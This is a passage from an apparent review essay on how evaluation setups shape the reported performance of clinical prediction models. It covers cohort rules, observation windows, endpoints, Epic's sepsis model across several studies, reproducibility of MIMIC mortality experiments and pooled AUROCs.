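The table can't show which trend reflects the true value of the extra data. The reproduction has the same number of stays (11,648) and the same death rate (13.01%) in all three rows, which suggests that the same patients were included each time, without having to stay 72 hours. If so, the 72-hour window of a patient who died at hour 60 would include the final decline, and the window of a patient who recovered quickly would run up to discharge. Some of the rise could come from records that extend to the outcome.

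The decline in the 2015 study is even harder to interpret. That study used clinical notes as well as measurements, its model was very different, and the comparison doesn't include its death rates. If it required patients to remain in the ICU until the window closed, the longer windows would have left a different group of patients, perhaps one whose outcomes were harder to predict. The model may also have handled long records poorly.

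A cleaner test fixes the patients and the prediction time and changes only how far back the data go. Johnson and Mark did this in *Real-time mortality prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, using windows of 4, 8 and 24 hours, and found no significant difference in performance. But in every case they included laboratory results from an extra 24 hours back, because staff measure them less often. The result therefore shows mainly that older vital signs added little, and is weaker evidence about older laboratory results.

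### Predicting at other times in the stay

Those windows came from an experiment on when to predict. Most mortality models predict at a fixed time early in the stay, but a model used for bedside monitoring has to work on any day. Johnson and Mark therefore picked one random moment in each of 50,488 ICU stays in MIMIC-III and predicted whether the patient would die in the hospital. Gradient boosting had an AUROC of 0.920 at these random times and 0.927 when it used the first 24 hours of every stay.

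The small difference is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two tasks are equally hard. Both versions included every stay of at least four hours, so in the first-day version some patients had already died or left the ICU before hour 24. In the random-time version, the researchers also removed data recorded after an order to limit treatment, so the model wouldn't learn from the withdrawal of care. Each stay counted once, whereas a monitor that runs every hour would score long stays far more often than short ones.

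The random-time models were then tested at fixed times before death, from 24 hours to zero. AUROC rose as death approached. Counting back from the event in this way is a reasonable check that a model responds to worsening illness, as long as nobody presents the result as bedside performance.

A model trained to predict at one time may not work well at others. Sherman and colleagues trained one mortality model only on data from 12 hours after admission and another on examples from the whole stay. When both had to update their predictions throughout the stay, the first had an AUROC of 0.821 and the second 0.882. Training the second model on six random examples from each patient's stay, so that long stays no longer dominated the training data, raised its AUROC to 0.900. The test gave every patient equal weight, so this gain came from a change in training, not in the task.

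The same choice arises over longer periods when patients have several hospital visits. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared models on eight tasks in EHRSHOT, a public set of hospital records, using either each patient's first eligible visit or the last. The table shows four of the tasks. Each score is the better result from two models that count how often each type of diagnosis and drug appears in the record.

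| Task | Prevalence, first / last visit | AUROC, first / last visit | AUPRC, first / last visit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readmission within 30 days | 8.2% / 0.5% | 0.741 / not reported | 0.250 / not reported |
| Transfer to the ICU | 4.5% / 4.6% | 0.844 / 0.850 | 0.274 / 0.189 |
| First diagnosis of pancreatic cancer within a year | 4.6% / 5.5% | 0.917 / 0.896 | 0.384 / 0.397 |
| First diagnosis of lupus within a year | 2.6% / 3.2% | 0.704 / 0.759 | 0.118 / 0.140 |

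The problem is clearest in readmission prediction, where using only each patient's last recorded visit removes nearly all the positives, because the patient usually didn't come back after it. Gao and colleagues left readmission out of the last-visit comparison because its prevalence was abnormally low. Choosing the last visit also requires information from the future, since nobody knows during a visit that it will be the last one in the database.

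For the other tasks, using the last visit gives the model a longer history, but the scores don't consistently improve. For ICU transfer, AUPRC fell by almost a third while prevalence and AUROC barely changed, so the model must have ranked patients less well near the top of the list. The higher AUROC for lupus may be partly due to chance, because only about 100 of the 3,864 first visits were positive, and only some of those are in the test set.

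### What the model may use from inside the window

A model may not use all the data in a 24-hour observation window. Logistic regression and gradient boosting use earlier measurements only through summaries. In YAIB's mortality task, these are the minimum, maximum, mean and count of each variable's measurements. Van de Water and colleagues tested the models without these summaries, which left them with little more than the latest known values. Each cell gives the score with the summaries, then without them.

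| Database | Logistic regression, AUROC | Logistic regression, AUPRC | Gradient boosting, AUROC | Gradient boosting, AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 0.837 / 0.822 | 0.529 / 0.508 | 0.845 / 0.835 | 0.537 / 0.509 |
| HiRID | 0.840 / 0.818 | 0.369 / 0.331 | 0.845 / 0.825 | 0.406 / 0.353 |
| eICU | 0.848 / 0.811 | 0.330 / 0.283 | 0.857 / 0.835 | 0.360 / 0.325 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.861 / 0.802 | 0.397 / 0.321 | 0.877 / 0.859 | 0.442 / 0.401 |

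The reported losses range from 4.0% to 19.1% for logistic regression and from 5.2% to 13.1% for gradient boosting. These figures match the relative drop in AUPRC, so they shouldn't be read as points of AUROC. Logistic regression's AUROC fell by 0.015 to 0.059. The largest drop, on MIMIC-IV, is more than three times the difference between the best and worst of YAIB's six models on that dataset.

The summaries also affect how strong a baseline looks. On MIMIC-IV, gradient boosting leads logistic regression by 0.016 AUROC when both have the summaries and by 0.057 when neither does. A paper whose logistic regression uses only the latest values may therefore make a more complex model look better than it is. Leaving out the summaries is a weakness in the model if the setup lets every model use the full 24 hours, but a change of task if the setup allows only current values.

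Van de Water and colleagues also removed age, sex, height and weight from the inputs. AUROC fell by only 0.002 to 0.005 for a transformer, a neural network that reads the whole sequence, and by 0.005 to 0.018 for logistic regression. Removing the same inputs can therefore affect some models more than others.

Inputs can also give a model information about time that staff wouldn't have. Sherman and colleagues note that an earlier sepsis model used length of stay as an input, which they take as a sign that its developers selected data by looking back from the outcome. An early version of Uddin and colleagues' model had the same flaw in its inputs, even though it predicted at a fixed hour after admission. A well-chosen prediction time doesn't help if one of the inputs comes from after it.

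Treatments can be a sign that doctors already suspect sepsis, so Moor and colleagues excluded several of them. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* addresses this by reporting two analyses, both using only data from the first 12 hours after admission. The main analysis leaves out treatments, and the second adds antibiotics, mechanical ventilation, abdominal surgery and certain drugs to see how much they contribute.

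Excluding treatment data from a model's inputs doesn't remove all information about treatment. Johnson and colleagues excluded explicit treatment data from their mortality models but kept the ratio of oxygen in a patient's blood to oxygen in the air supplied. They note that this value usually appears only for patients on mechanical ventilation, so its presence alone can indicate the treatment.

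## One deployed sepsis model scored under several setups

In many of the experiments described so far, researchers retrained the model when the task changed. But even a single trained model, like the one a hospital buys, can score very differently under different setups. The best-documented case is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a leading supplier of hospital record software in the US. Epic reported in May 2025 that 125 healthcare organizations were running version 1 and 78 were running version 2.

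Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the northeastern US. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters (hospital visits or stays) from early 2023, with Sepsis-3 as the label. From March to August 2024, it scored every adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, over 198,494 encounters. Staff never saw the scores, so alerts could not have changed anyone's treatment. The model stayed the same throughout, so differences in its measured performance come from the setup or from chance.

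In the table, each encounter counts once. Its score is the highest one the model gave before sepsis began, or before discharge if the patient never had sepsis.

| Endpoint and patients | Prevalence | AUROC | AUPRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1, all encounters | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3, all encounters | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, all encounters | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Sepsis-3, admitted from the emergency department | 10.0% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
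| Sepsis-3, "immediate" triage level | 18.2% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Sepsis-3, "less urgent" triage level | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

### Changing the definition

SEP-1 is the US government's quality measure for sepsis care. The version of its sepsis definition used here requires organ dysfunction and at least two signs of inflammation. The model has its highest AUROC on this definition, although its developers trained it on Sepsis-3.

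Dutta and colleagues don't test why the AUROC differs between definitions, but timing may be part of the reason. The median time from arrival to onset was 5.8 hours under SEP-1, 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3 and 1.7 hours under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and the AUROCs rank in the same order. A later onset gives the model more data and more chances to produce a high score. SEP-1 also relies on vital signs and laboratory values, which are among the model's inputs. It seems to select sicker patients too, since 22% died in the hospital, the highest share under the three definitions.

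Sepsis-3 has the highest AUPRC because it has the highest prevalence. The AUPRC is about 13 times chance level for SEP-1, 8 times for Sepsis-3 and 6 times for the Adult Sepsis Event, the same order as by AUROC.

### Changing the patients

Under Sepsis-3, AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.75 when the evaluation includes only patients admitted from the emergency department. This is probably mainly because it excludes the patients who went home, who make up about 70% of all patients without sepsis and are easy to distinguish from septic patients. If the model ranks a septic patient above a hospitalized patient without sepsis 75% of the time, it must rank a septic patient above a patient who went home about 95% of the time to reach 0.89 overall.

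Length of stay may also matter. Half of the septic patients admitted from the emergency department met the criteria within 2.9 hours of arrival, so their highest score often comes from a short period, while the highest score for an admitted patient without sepsis may come from a stay of days.

AUPRC barely changes (0.24 and 0.26), even though prevalence more than triples. Patients who went home mostly had low scores, so removing them has little effect on precision near the top of the ranking.

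Under the Adult Sepsis Event definition, the same restriction lowers AUROC from 0.85 to 0.69. This definition includes a four-day antibiotic rule, and only six of the 135,163 patients who went home from the emergency department met it. The cohort of all encounters therefore includes a very large group that is negative almost by definition. Changing both the endpoint and the cohort can lower the same model's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.69.

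AUROC and AUPRC move in opposite directions across triage levels, so the model appears to work best for the less urgent patients when judged by AUROC and for the most urgent ones when judged by AUPRC.

### Changing the unit of scoring

The AUROC under Sepsis-3 is 0.84 instead of 0.89 when each prediction is scored separately on whether sepsis begins within the next eight hours. This setup also tests timing, because a high score two days before onset counts as a false alarm.

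This per-prediction AUROC also depends on where the patient is at the time. It is 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in the ICU. Dutta and colleagues attribute the differences to case mix, since ICU patients are more alike in risk and many have abnormal vital signs whether or not sepsis is developing. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, a study of another hospital, found that 95.1% of individual variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in the ICU. The number of patients in each unit also affects significance, so these percentages don't measure how much harder the ICU task is.

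### Counting only predictions made before doctors act

Doctors often suspect sepsis well before the patient meets the formal criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time defined by Sepsis-3. A model can therefore predict sepsis before that time without giving doctors any new information.

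Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for version 1 of Epic's model. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and an endpoint that combined the Adult Sepsis Event and SEP-1 definitions. They scored the same model three times, changing only which predictions counted. They treated orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps show how severe an infection is) as signs that doctors had acted.

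| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sensitivity at the alert threshold | Precision at the alert threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All until discharge, including those after onset | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’*, 2024). Version 1, for example, uses antibiotics as an input.

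But such inputs don't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Earlier predictions are harder for any model because the patient is less ill and the record contains less. The extra 0.06 that Epic's model lost is better evidence of its reliance on doctors' actions than the full drop is.

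Using each patient's highest score may also explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, and most had one of these orders even earlier. Patients without sepsis typically stayed more than three days, and those who never had such an order kept all their scores.

Dutta and colleagues applied the same test to version 2 and concluded that its performance did not drop significantly. Under Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event, AUROC did not fall when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a culture or an antibiotic can itself set the onset time under both definitions, so the main analysis had already removed most of the predictions that this test would remove. SEP-1 sets onset by inflammation and organ dysfunction, so the test could have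 a larger effect there, and AUROC did fall slightly.

Lactate orders don't define sepsis onset under Sepsis-3, but counting only predictions made before the first order lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75 and raised AUPRC from 0.24 to 0.38. Earlier predictions alone would be unlikely to raise AUPRC, so the set of patients probably changed too. If the analysis kept only patients who eventually had a lactate order, it would have removed many mildly ill patients and raised prevalence. The most urgent triage group had a similar AUROC (0.74) and AUPRC (0.34). The drop in AUROC therefore can't show how much the model depends on the lactate order.

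Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on version 2 in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. For septic patients, they moved the cutoff for counting predictions from onset back to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if one came earlier, and AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Version 1 did worse on the same patients, so its weakness before treatment seems to come at least partly from the model itself.

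Neither version has been shown to find cases that doctors miss entirely, because a patient who never gets a culture and antibiotics can't count as septic under Sepsis-3.

### Which disagreements come from the setup

Published AUROCs for Epic's sepsis model run from 0.47 to 0.94. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to the problem by reporting 0.63 for version 1 at the University of Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) later pooled three studies of version 1 and got 0.65. The table lists the main results, with one score per patient or encounter unless noted.

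| Version | Evaluation | Setup | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Epic | Billing codes, with onset when a clinician acted | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues (2021) | Michigan inpatients, before onset | 0.63 |
| 1 | Kamran and colleagues | Michigan inpatients, before onset | 0.62 |
| 1 | Nine hospitals pooled by Patel and colleagues | Inpatients, one study | 0.54–0.72 |
| 1 | Wong and colleagues (2026) | Four health systems, Sepsis-3, before onset | 0.65–0.84 |
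| 2 | Wong and colleagues (2026) | The same patients and setup | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Dutta and colleagues | Nine hospitals, Sepsis-3, before onset | 0.89 |
| 2, not locally tuned | *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* | Three Boston-area hospitals, Sepsis-3 with quick SOFA | 0.86 per patient, 0.62 per prediction |

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's AUROC of 0.63 probably comes from how each defined the endpoint. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, explains that Epic identified sepsis by billing codes and set onset at the time a clinician intervened. He says that Epic "isn't wrong" and that the two sides define sepsis and its timing differently. The hospitals also differed, so the endpoint may not explain the whole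 gap. Epic responded that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising the threshold would do that without changing the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

The model's score also varies by hospital. In the nine-hospital study, its AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at each of two hospitals where less than 5% did. Each hospital contributed more than 33,000 encounters, so chance can't explain a difference this large. Differences in case mix might explain it, and so might a model that suits some hospitals poorly.

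The four health systems in the 2026 study used the same definition, but version 2's score still ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. The mix of patients differed greatly. The median encounter lasted 0.9 days at Michigan and 0.2 days at MetroHealth, which suggests that MetroHealth had many more brief emergency visits. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had no blood count. This removed 30% of septic encounters at Michigan and 10% at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

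Version 2 seems to be a better model than version 1, since it scored higher on the same patients at all four sites, but the improvement is easy to overstate. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of one emergency department in which version 2 scored 0.90 and version 1 scored 0.77, a gain of 0.13. Comparing the 0.63 from 2021 with the 0.89 at Mass General Brigham would give a gain of 0.26, twice as large.

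Version 2's per-prediction score was 0.62 in the Boston-area study and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, both with an eight-hour horizon. Only Mass General Brigham had trained the model on its own patients. The Boston-area study also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so it compared patients only with others at the same point in their stay. Most sepsis there began in the first 12 hours, and the model's scores were also highest early on. Pooling all hours would raise the AUROC because of this pattern, even if the model could not tell which newly arrived patients would develop sepsis. The 0.62 may reflect the lack of local training, the averaging, the use of quick SOFA or all three.

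According to that study, taking each patient's highest score inflates AUROC, partly because patients without sepsis have short stays and so fewer chances for a false alarm. Their median stay was 4.7 hours in that study but 86 hours in Kamran and colleagues' inpatient cohort, where the same method may have lowered the AUROC instead.

### What to ask about a vendor's figure

For version 2, Epic's own tests at three health systems gave AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 according to Dutta and colleagues, and 0.83 to 0.86 according to Wong and colleagues. A hospital that sees such a range should ask the vendor for the details that would change it:

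- How did the vendor define sepsis, and what event set the time of onset?
- What share of the patients went home from the emergency department, and what is the AUROC among those who stayed?
- Does the figure count patients or predictions, and over what horizon?
- Does it include predictions made after a doctor had ordered tests or treatment?
- Which septic patients did the vendor leave out, and why?
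- Did the vendor train or tune the model at the hospitals where it was tested?

A hospital also can't simply copy another hospital's alert threshold. To catch 60% of septic patients, the four health systems in the 2026 study needed thresholds from 14 to 37. Precision at those thresholds ranged from 13% to 26%.

The most reliable way for a hospital to judge the model is to run it silently on its own patients, as Mass General Brigham did. At a threshold of 9, the model would have flagged 21% of all encounters and caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a median warning time of 3.4 hours. Staff would have had to evaluate about nine flagged patients to find one with sepsis. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18. At that threshold, the model would have flagged 36% of these patients and caught 69% of the sepsis cases among them, and staff would have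 had to evaluate about five flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

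## How often published results can be compared, and why researchers adapt tasks

Several groups have tested Epic's sepsis model, so readers can see how much its score depends on the setup, but most models are not tested a second time. *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 39 (11%) had tested the model at a hospital that did not supply the training data.

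Without such tests, readers may judge a model by comparing its score with those in other papers. The 2023 review *Predicting Hospital Ward Admission from the Emergency Department* compares 14 studies this way. It ranks a US study first with an AUROC of 0.92, a Spanish study second with 0.894 and another US study third with 0.877.

The argument against this kind of comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

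1. A score depends on both the model and the task setup.
2. Papers that use the same task name often use different setups.
3. A change of setup can move a score by as much as the gain claimed for a new model, or by more.
4. Therefore, a higher score in one paper does not by itself show that its model is better than a model in another paper.

Scores depend on the task setup because of how the metrics work, and experiments show that the effect can be large. On HiRID, changing a cohort rule by six hours moved AUROC three times as much as the choice of model did. How much this matters in practice depends on how often papers change the setup. If nearly every paper on ICU mortality used the same setup, comparing their scores would rarely mislead anyone. In the review by Rockenschaub and colleagues, 206 of the 355 studies used a version of MIMIC, but studies that share a data source may still differ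 in every other part of the setup.

### Rebuilding 38 mortality experiments

*Reproducibility in critical care*, cited earlier for its comparison of 24-, 48- and 72-hour windows, covers 38 experiments from 28 MIMIC mortality studies. In it, Johnson and colleagues tried to rebuild each cohort from its published description alone.

The published experiments covered eight endpoints, from death in the hospital to death within two years of discharge. Twenty-two experiments used in-hospital death as the endpoint, with observation windows from five hours to the entire stay. Four of these used the same 4,000 stays and 48-hour window because they took their data from a public prediction contest held in 2012. Each of the other 18 had its own combination of window and inclusion rules. Therefore, only six of the 231 possible pairs among these 22 experiments (under 3%) match on cohort, window and endpoint.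 The sample is small and the studies are old, but all of them would appear in a search for "in-hospital mortality prediction on MIMIC".

In about half of the 38 experiments, the rebuilt cohort was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one, and the largest gap was 11,767 patients. Seven cohorts matched the published size exactly, but only because the contest or a random sample of a set size had fixed the number of patients in advance. The table shows five of the experiments, with the AUROC of gradient boosting on the rebuilt cohort in the last column.

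| Published experiment | Stays, published / rebuilt | Death rate, published / rebuilt | Published AUROC | Gradient boosting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-hospital death, adults with more than six clinical notes | 10,202 / 21,969 | not given / 13.5% | 0.812 | 0.878 |
| In-hospital death, medical ICU stays of 17 to 500 hours | 9,683 / 18,396 | 10.7% / 14.7% | 0.880 | 0.933 |
| In-hospital death, septic patients with no missing data | 2,002 / 2,251 | 21.1% / 39.6% | 0.822 | 0.790 |
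| In-hospital death, benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues | 42,276 / 45,493 | not given / 10.5% | 0.863 | 0.941 |
| Death within 30 days of hospital discharge, data from the entire stay | 31,244 / 29,572 | 3.7% / 16.4% | 0.858 | 0.959 |

Many papers left out basic details, such as the minimum stay, the age at which a patient counts as an adult, or how they handled repeat stays. Some descriptions were ambiguous. "Medical ICU patients", for example, could mean patients in the medical unit or patients under the care of the medical service, who sometimes occupy beds in another unit. The last row of the table probably reflects a rule that seemed too obvious to mention. A study of death after discharge would normally exclude patients who died in the hospital, but Johnson and colleagues found no such rule in the text, so their version included these patients.

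Tasks may differ even when the number of patients is similar. One of the closest matches was a cohort described in full in a PhD thesis. The reproduction had 10,696 stays, close to the original's 10,066, but its death rate was 6.35%, compared with 17.0% in the original.

Only three of the 28 papers had open code. The study may understate the problem because Johnson and colleagues dropped two papers whose criteria were too complex to rebuild. It may also overstate the problem because they did not contact any authors and because they used MIMIC-III to rebuild studies of its predecessor, MIMIC-II, which recorded the start and end of ICU stays slightly differently.

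### Did simple models really match the published ones?

Johnson and colleagues also trained two standard models on each rebuilt cohort, using a simple set of features and no tuning. Logistic regression matched or beat the published AUROC in 14 of the 22 experiments on in-hospital death (64%), and gradient boosting did so in 18 (82%).

In these results, the published models seem to have added little, though Johnson and colleagues caution that imperfect reproduction confounds the comparison. They also point out that many of the studies had another aim, such as summarizing a patient's condition, and predicted mortality only as a "sanity check".

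The benchmark of Harutyunyan and colleagues shows how serious the confounding can be. Its mortality task has 21,139 stays, all of at least 48 hours. The reproduction has 45,493 stays, so it seems to have left out the 48-hour minimum. Gradient boosting's score, which appears to lead by 0.078, therefore comes from a different task, one that includes many patients who died or went home within two days.

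The four contest experiments allow a fairer comparison because everyone used the same patients. In these, gradient boosting scored 0.846 and beat three of the four published results, one by less than 0.001. Logistic regression scored 0.827 and beat only one. In the other 18 experiments, logistic regression beat the published result 13 times. Four experiments are too few for a firm conclusion, but some of those 13 wins may well have come from cohorts that were easier than the originals.

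The reproduction also gives a rough measure of how much the setup matters. The same gradient boosting recipe scored from 0.790 to 0.982 across the 22 versions of the in-hospital mortality task. Some of this range is due to chance, since the smallest cohort had only 350 patients, but most of it probably comes from differences in the cohorts and windows, because the method barely changed.

### What happened to one benchmark

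Even after a benchmark is published, few papers may use the same setup. In *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data*, Bellamy, Beam and Celi (2020) searched 1,127 publications for benchmarks that used structured medical data and fixed the dataset, split, task and metric. Three intensive care benchmarks qualified, but only one had enough matching results to analyze. Of the other two, one had just appeared and had no citations. The other had about 80 citations but offered six sets of inputs and eight definitions of mortality, so few papers had used the same combination.

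The remaining benchmark, by Harutyunyan and colleagues, had about 190 citations. Bellamy and colleagues found that 19 of the citing papers developed models with exactly the same setup.

That is 10% of the citations, but it isn't a compliance rate. Some papers cited the benchmark only as background and never meant to use it. The share among papers that did use it must be higher, but Bellamy and colleagues don't report how many there were. They do say that many papers used the benchmark with changes that prevent a direct comparison, and they give examples of each kind:

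- using only a subset of the patients, such as those who also have bedside waveform recordings
- changing how the data were cleaned and prepared
- dividing the patients differently between training and testing
- redefining the task
- adding exclusion criteria
- combining several of these changes

Even the 19 matching papers did not all give their models the same inputs. Bellamy and colleagues counted 210 models, although their introduction says 178. Of the 210 models, 172 used the benchmark's default data. The other 38 had a different setup, with 18 using additional data from MIMIC-III and 20 using data from elsewhere.

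Bellamy and colleagues then fitted a line to the best score from each paper to look for progress over time, and found no significant trend in any of the four tasks. This is weak evidence that methods had stopped improving, because the lines were based on few points. Thirteen of the 19 papers covered the mortality task, and only three covered length of stay. Some papers aimed to make models easier to interpret or to estimate their uncertainty while keeping the score the same. The scores may also have been close to the best achievable, but nobody knows what that is for a task such as mortality prediction.

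The shared setup made it possible to compare model types across papers. On average, LSTMs scored significantly higher than logistic regression on decompensation (0.898 against 0.870) and phenotyping (0.770 against 0.738). They also scored higher on mortality (0.850 against 0.834), but that difference was not significant.

### Sepsis studies and more recent reviews

Sepsis papers are even harder to compare, because they also define the endpoint differently. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 22 studies. Twelve used a version of the older Sepsis-2 criteria, nine used Sepsis-3, and one used labels from clinicians. Sepsis prevalence ranged from 3.3% to 63.6%.

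Researchers who count back from sepsis onset have to choose a comparable moment for patients without sepsis, and 16 of the 22 studies did not describe how they chose it. Only two shared the code for their analysis and labels. The reviewers decided against a meta-analysis because it "would carry little meaning".

Results can be hard to compare even when studies use the same database and the same named definition. Two of the studies used Sepsis-3 on MIMIC-III, took records from the same charting system, set the minimum age at 15 and required onset at least seven hours into the ICU stay. Desautels and colleagues counted 1,840 septic patients and reported an AUROC of 0.88 at the time of onset, while an earlier paper by Moor's group counted 570 and reported 0.91. The difference of 0.03 is about the size of a typical gain from a better model, but it could also come from the different patient groups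 or from the number of variables, which was eight in the first study and 44 in the second.

More recent reviews describe similar problems. According to *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), researchers still struggle to replicate MIMIC results because papers describe their cohorts too loosely and their data preparation code is unpublished. *Diabetic Foot Ulcer Classification Models Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) reports that most studies in that field did not clearly describe who was eligible. Von Rekowski, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Blood biomarker trajectories in ICU-directed prediction models*, found that methods varied widely across 47 studies and that only 21% of the studies reported any validation.

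In *Translational Gaps in Graph Transformers for Longitudinal EHR Prediction*, Tadigotla (2026) examined one model, GT-BEHRT, which predicts heart failure within a year with an AUROC of 0.944. Its developers excluded patients with fewer than two visits. Tadigotla argues that this may inflate performance, and that the developers did too little to test other definitions of heart failure or other prediction horizons.

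These sources assess reporting quality and don't count matching setups, so they can't be used to update the 2017 and 2020 figures. But they suggest that the causes Johnson and colleagues identified are still common.

### What a pooled AUROC means

Many systematic reviews average the scores they find. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* (Lv, Gao and Yu, 2026) did this for models that predict death within about three months. Across 50 studies, the pooled AUROC on data not used in training was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.80).

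The interval is narrow because it describes the uncertainty about the average, not the range of scores that a hospital should expect from a particular model. An estimated 98.6% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance (the I² statistic).

Many of those differences are between tasks rather than models. Lv and colleagues combined death in the ICU, death in the hospital, and death within 28, 30 or 90 days. One of the models they reviewed uses a blood count from day 7, and at least two use the length of the ICU stay, so these models could not make predictions early in the stay. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that differences in patients, outcomes and time windows may be among the main reasons for the variation.

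The pooled AUROC therefore doesn't describe performance on any single task. It would change if more of the studies had predicted 90-day mortality instead of ICU mortality, even if the methods were no better or worse.

A prediction interval would show the spread more clearly, because it estimates where a new study's result is likely to fall. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a 2026 review of models for a facial pain disorder, reports enough to calculate a rough one. Its pooled AUROC on training data was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.82 to 0.90). The variance between studies was 0.0055, which is a standard deviation of about 0.074 if the variance is on the AUROC scale. Two standard deviations on either side of the pooled AUROC gives a range from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

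Pooled scores are also a poor way to rank methods. In the review by Lv and colleagues, logistic regression averaged 0.81 over 46 studies, while k-nearest neighbors, which predicts from the most similar past patients, averaged 0.68 over eight. The highest score, 0.94, came from a deep learning model that appeared in only one study, and Lv and colleagues warn against relying on it. The other averages are also hard to compare, because each comes from a different set of studies. Many of the studies tested several methods on the same patients, so a reviewer could instead calculate the difference between two methods within each study and pool those differences.

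Rockenschaub and colleagues used this approach to measure how models perform at new hospitals. For each model, they compared the AUROC at the new hospital with the AUROC on held-out data from the original one, then pooled the changes. On average, the AUROC fell by 0.037. This average change is easier to interpret than an average score because each change comes from one model and usually one endpoint, but the patients still differ between hospitals. In 9.1% of cases, the AUROC rose by more than 0.05 at the new hospital, which they take as a sign that the case mix differed enough to make the two scores incomparable. They recommend also training a model on the new hospital's own data to show what score is achievable there.

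### Good reasons to change a task

Researchers often change a task to fit a clinical need. The experiments that Johnson and colleagues rebuilt include separate mortality models for patients with acute kidney injury and for patients with bleeding around the brain. A score from a general ICU cohort wouldn't show how well a model ranks the patients within either group.

Missing variables can also force researchers to change a task, as when van de Water and colleagues had to use death in the ICU as their endpoint. Even a new version of the same database can lack variables that the old one had. MIMIC-II included precalculated severity scores, and some studies used only patients who had one. MIMIC-III does not include these scores, so users have to compute them with separate code, which may produce scores for a different set of patients. One study that required a score had 14,739 stays, but its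 reproduction had 21,738.

Some models need inputs that not every patient has, such as clinical notes or bedside waveform recordings. In one of the rebuilt studies, Ghassemi and colleagues required more than 100 words of notes, which left 19,308 patients. In a later study, they also required more than six notes, which left 10,202. When Johnson and colleagues rebuilt this second cohort, their count differed by 11,767 patients. Requiring notes is reasonable for a model that uses them, but patients with many notes may differ from the rest, so a score for those patients isn't comparable with one for all patients.

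Researchers sometimes also adapt a task to make training more stable. In three of the sepsis studies that Moor and colleagues reviewed, researchers balanced the classes for this reason, so the prevalence was exactly 50%. This does no harm if the test set keeps the real prevalence, but if the test set is balanced too, precision and AUPRC will be much higher than they would be on a ward.

Researchers sometimes adapt a task because the usual setup is flawed. Futoma and colleagues at first compared septic patients at onset with other patients at discharge, but later concluded that this was too easy. They then matched patients by relative point in the stay, so a patient whose sepsis began three quarters of the way through was compared with a patient without sepsis three quarters of the way through their own stay. Performance dropped sharply. Moor's group instead matched patients by hours since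 admission, so that a model couldn't score well merely by detecting that one group had shorter stays.

Researchers may also change a task without knowing it. When a published description is incomplete, anyone trying to follow the setup has to guess the missing rules, and the reproduction by Johnson and colleagues shows that even careful guesses can be far off.

### Choosing a setup because it flatters the model

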